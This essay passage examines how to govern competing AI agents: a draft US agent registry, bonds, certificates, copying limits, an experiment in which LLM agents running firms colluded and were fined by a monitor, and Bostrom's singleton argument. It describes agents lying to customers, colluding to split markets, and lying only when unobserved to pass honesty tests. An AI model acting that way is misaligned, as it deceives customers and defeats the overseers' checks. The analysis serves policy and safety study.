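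US Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act in June 2026. It would create a federal registry of trusted agents with duties like those of a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act in a client's interest (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission would set safety and identity standards and certify independent reviewers (蕃新聞, *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單*, 2026). Online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to let users choose at least one approved provider.

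Access to those customers could be worth far more to an agent than a 5 percent advantage from lying. But the duty is to the agent's own user. An agent that invents a rival quote to get its user a discount may be serving that user well, so the draft would protect users from dishonesty more than it would protect suppliers.

### Bonds, certificates and copying limits

A *bond* is money that a deployer deposits in advance and loses if someone proves misconduct. It makes the penalty harder to escape, since a deployer who changes an agent's name or goes bankrupt has already paid. If lying earns each copy an extra 5 per cycle and the chance of discovery is 1 percent, a bond of 500 per copy cancels the gain. The bond has to grow with the number of copies, because a single deposit of 500 for 5,000 copies would put only 0.1 at stake for each.

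Honest deployers also have to tie up money in a bond. This does not disadvantage them against dishonest rivals who post the same bond, but it favours large firms that can borrow cheaply. Bonds are familiar in trades such as building, but using them for AI agents is still only an idea.

If enough customers insist that agents be certified, developers have a reason to compete on the qualities the certificate describes. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates could state which tools an agent can use, how it handles sensitive information or how much it may do without human approval. Certifying only the developer would achieve little where many users modify their agents. Some regulated fields, such as health, already set quality standards for software, but a general certificate for agents is still a proposal.

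Limits on copying reduce dishonest agents' advantage without anyone having to detect a lie. Suppose the number of honest copies stays constant and the number of dishonest copies would grow by 5 percent per cycle. If no agent may increase its copies by more than 1 percent per cycle, honest agents take about 440 cycles to fall from 90 to 10 percent of the population, compared with 90 cycles without the limit. The limit gives courts and customers more time, but it also slows the spread of a better and more honest agent.

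Another limit would forbid agents from starting copies of themselves unless a named person accepts responsibility for each copy. It would mainly affect agents that pay for their own computing, which might otherwise have no owner for a court to fine. These limits, too, are only proposals, and they would be hard to enforce on models that anyone can download.

### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested penalties on agents that could collude. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products in a *Cournot market*, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could still divide the market by each making a different product, leaving each firm close to a monopoly.

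The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six pairings. The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rule. In the second, the agents' instructions banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output and market shares, and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines, then suspension from the market. The fines were 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms could earn back their good standing.

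The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in the competitive equilibrium.

| Average over 90 runs | No rule | Written ban | Enforced fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

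The written ban made little difference overall, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced the score in all six pairings. It involved 427 fines and 303 warnings, but only 12 suspensions.

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, penalties deter collusion when pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that evidence triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. This is the penalty calculation in money instead of copies. For example, if every round of collusion brings a fine of 35 percent of profit, collusion pays only if it raises profit before the fine by more than about 54 percent.

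The experiment probably overstates how well fines would work elsewhere. The program could see every firm's output, whereas most lies to customers leave no public record. The collusion score also relies on the same two signs, specialisation and dominance, that the program used to detect collusion, so agents could lower the score by avoiding those signs without competing harder. The fall in profit is not conclusive evidence of more competition, because the fines may account for part of it.

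The enforcement condition also gave agents a new notice each round about their status and how to recover it, while the written ban never changed. A fourth group with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered. Written rules can work in other settings, as the instruction against coercing other agents did. No agent gained or lost copies, so the experiment shows that penalties change incentives, but not whether they would stop dishonest agents from multiplying.

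### Where such rules fail

If detection is rare enough, removing the lineage is too small a penalty. Suppose the chance that families discover their filter leaves lead in the water is only 0.1 percent per cycle. To cancel a 5 percent advantage, the deployer would have to lose the equivalent of about 48 times the whole lineage, and few firms have that much to lose.

A regulator could look for lies instead of waiting for victims to complain. If an agent lies in one conversation in twenty, an inspector who poses as a customer once per cycle has a 5 percent chance of catching it each cycle. That is just enough to remove the advantage of lying if the penalty is removal of the agent's whole lineage. Exact copying lowers the cost of inspection because testing one copy provides evidence about all the others.

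Testing agents for honesty works only if they can't tell inspectors from customers. Suppose 900 agents in a market are honest, 50 lie to everyone, and 50 lie only when they are confident nobody is testing them. A test removes the agents that lie to everyone and certifies the rest. If the remaining liars have a 5 percent advantage per cycle over the honest agents, they make up half of this fully certified market after about 59 cycles.

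Similarly, the company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certificate. Dishonest sites presumably had more to gain from the certificate. Penalties for false certificates would give certifiers a stronger reason to check.

Deployers can also avoid a rule by moving. If it depends on where an agent's computers are, the filter shop can rent computers in a country without it. A rule that depends on where the customers are is harder to avoid, because the shop would have to give up those customers. But a firm that lies freely in other countries can still use the profits to expand at home.

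### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom thinks moving production is only part of the problem, because countries compete too. A country that protects activities at the expense of output will grow more slowly than one that doesn't. If the first grows by 2 percent a year and the second by 3 percent, the first country's economy halves relative to the second's in about 71 years. Selection then continues between countries, even after the government has stopped it within its own borders.

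He considers two ways to protect agents that value things other than growth. One is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. He rejects this as a complete solution because some people already have ruthless preferences, and because growth and learning can produce new variants even if every copy is exact. Preventing all ruthless variants might require a society that never changed.

The other is to change what evolution rewards. He would rather tax uploads that outsource their thinking to specialised modules than ban the practice. A tax would let outsourcing continue where it is most productive, and the government could use the revenue to subsidise minds it wanted to preserve. He doubts that people would pay enough voluntarily, because even if a million people wanted such minds to survive, each would know that their own contribution made almost no difference.

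Since a country that did this alone could fall behind, Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that included means of enforcement. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom identifies their common feature as the ability to solve global coordination problems. A singleton would have no outside rivals, so it could adopt policies that reduced output without falling behind.

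He concedes that a singleton might also allow an oppressive regime to become global and permanent. The risk comes from the same lack of rivals that makes the remedy work. A badly governed country today can lose people and business to its neighbours, or lose a war. A singleton would face none of these pressures, and its power to remove any dishonest lineage would also let it remove agents that criticised it.

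Honesty in trade may not require such a body. Bostrom's argument applies to policies that lower a country's total output, and he exempts those that raise it. Enforcing honesty may well raise output, because markets shrink or collapse when buyers cannot trust sellers. A country that punished lying agents could then grow faster than its neighbours, even though each lie would have profited the firm whose agent told it.

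Caution about biological weapons is harder to protect country by country, since one permissive agent in a lax country could cause harm everywhere. Governments could agree on limits for the most dangerous agents and leave everything else to national law. Even this would require giving inspectors access to the world's large data centres. Shulman's joint monitoring teams would divide that power among rivals instead of giving it to one authority, and each side could raise the alarm independently.
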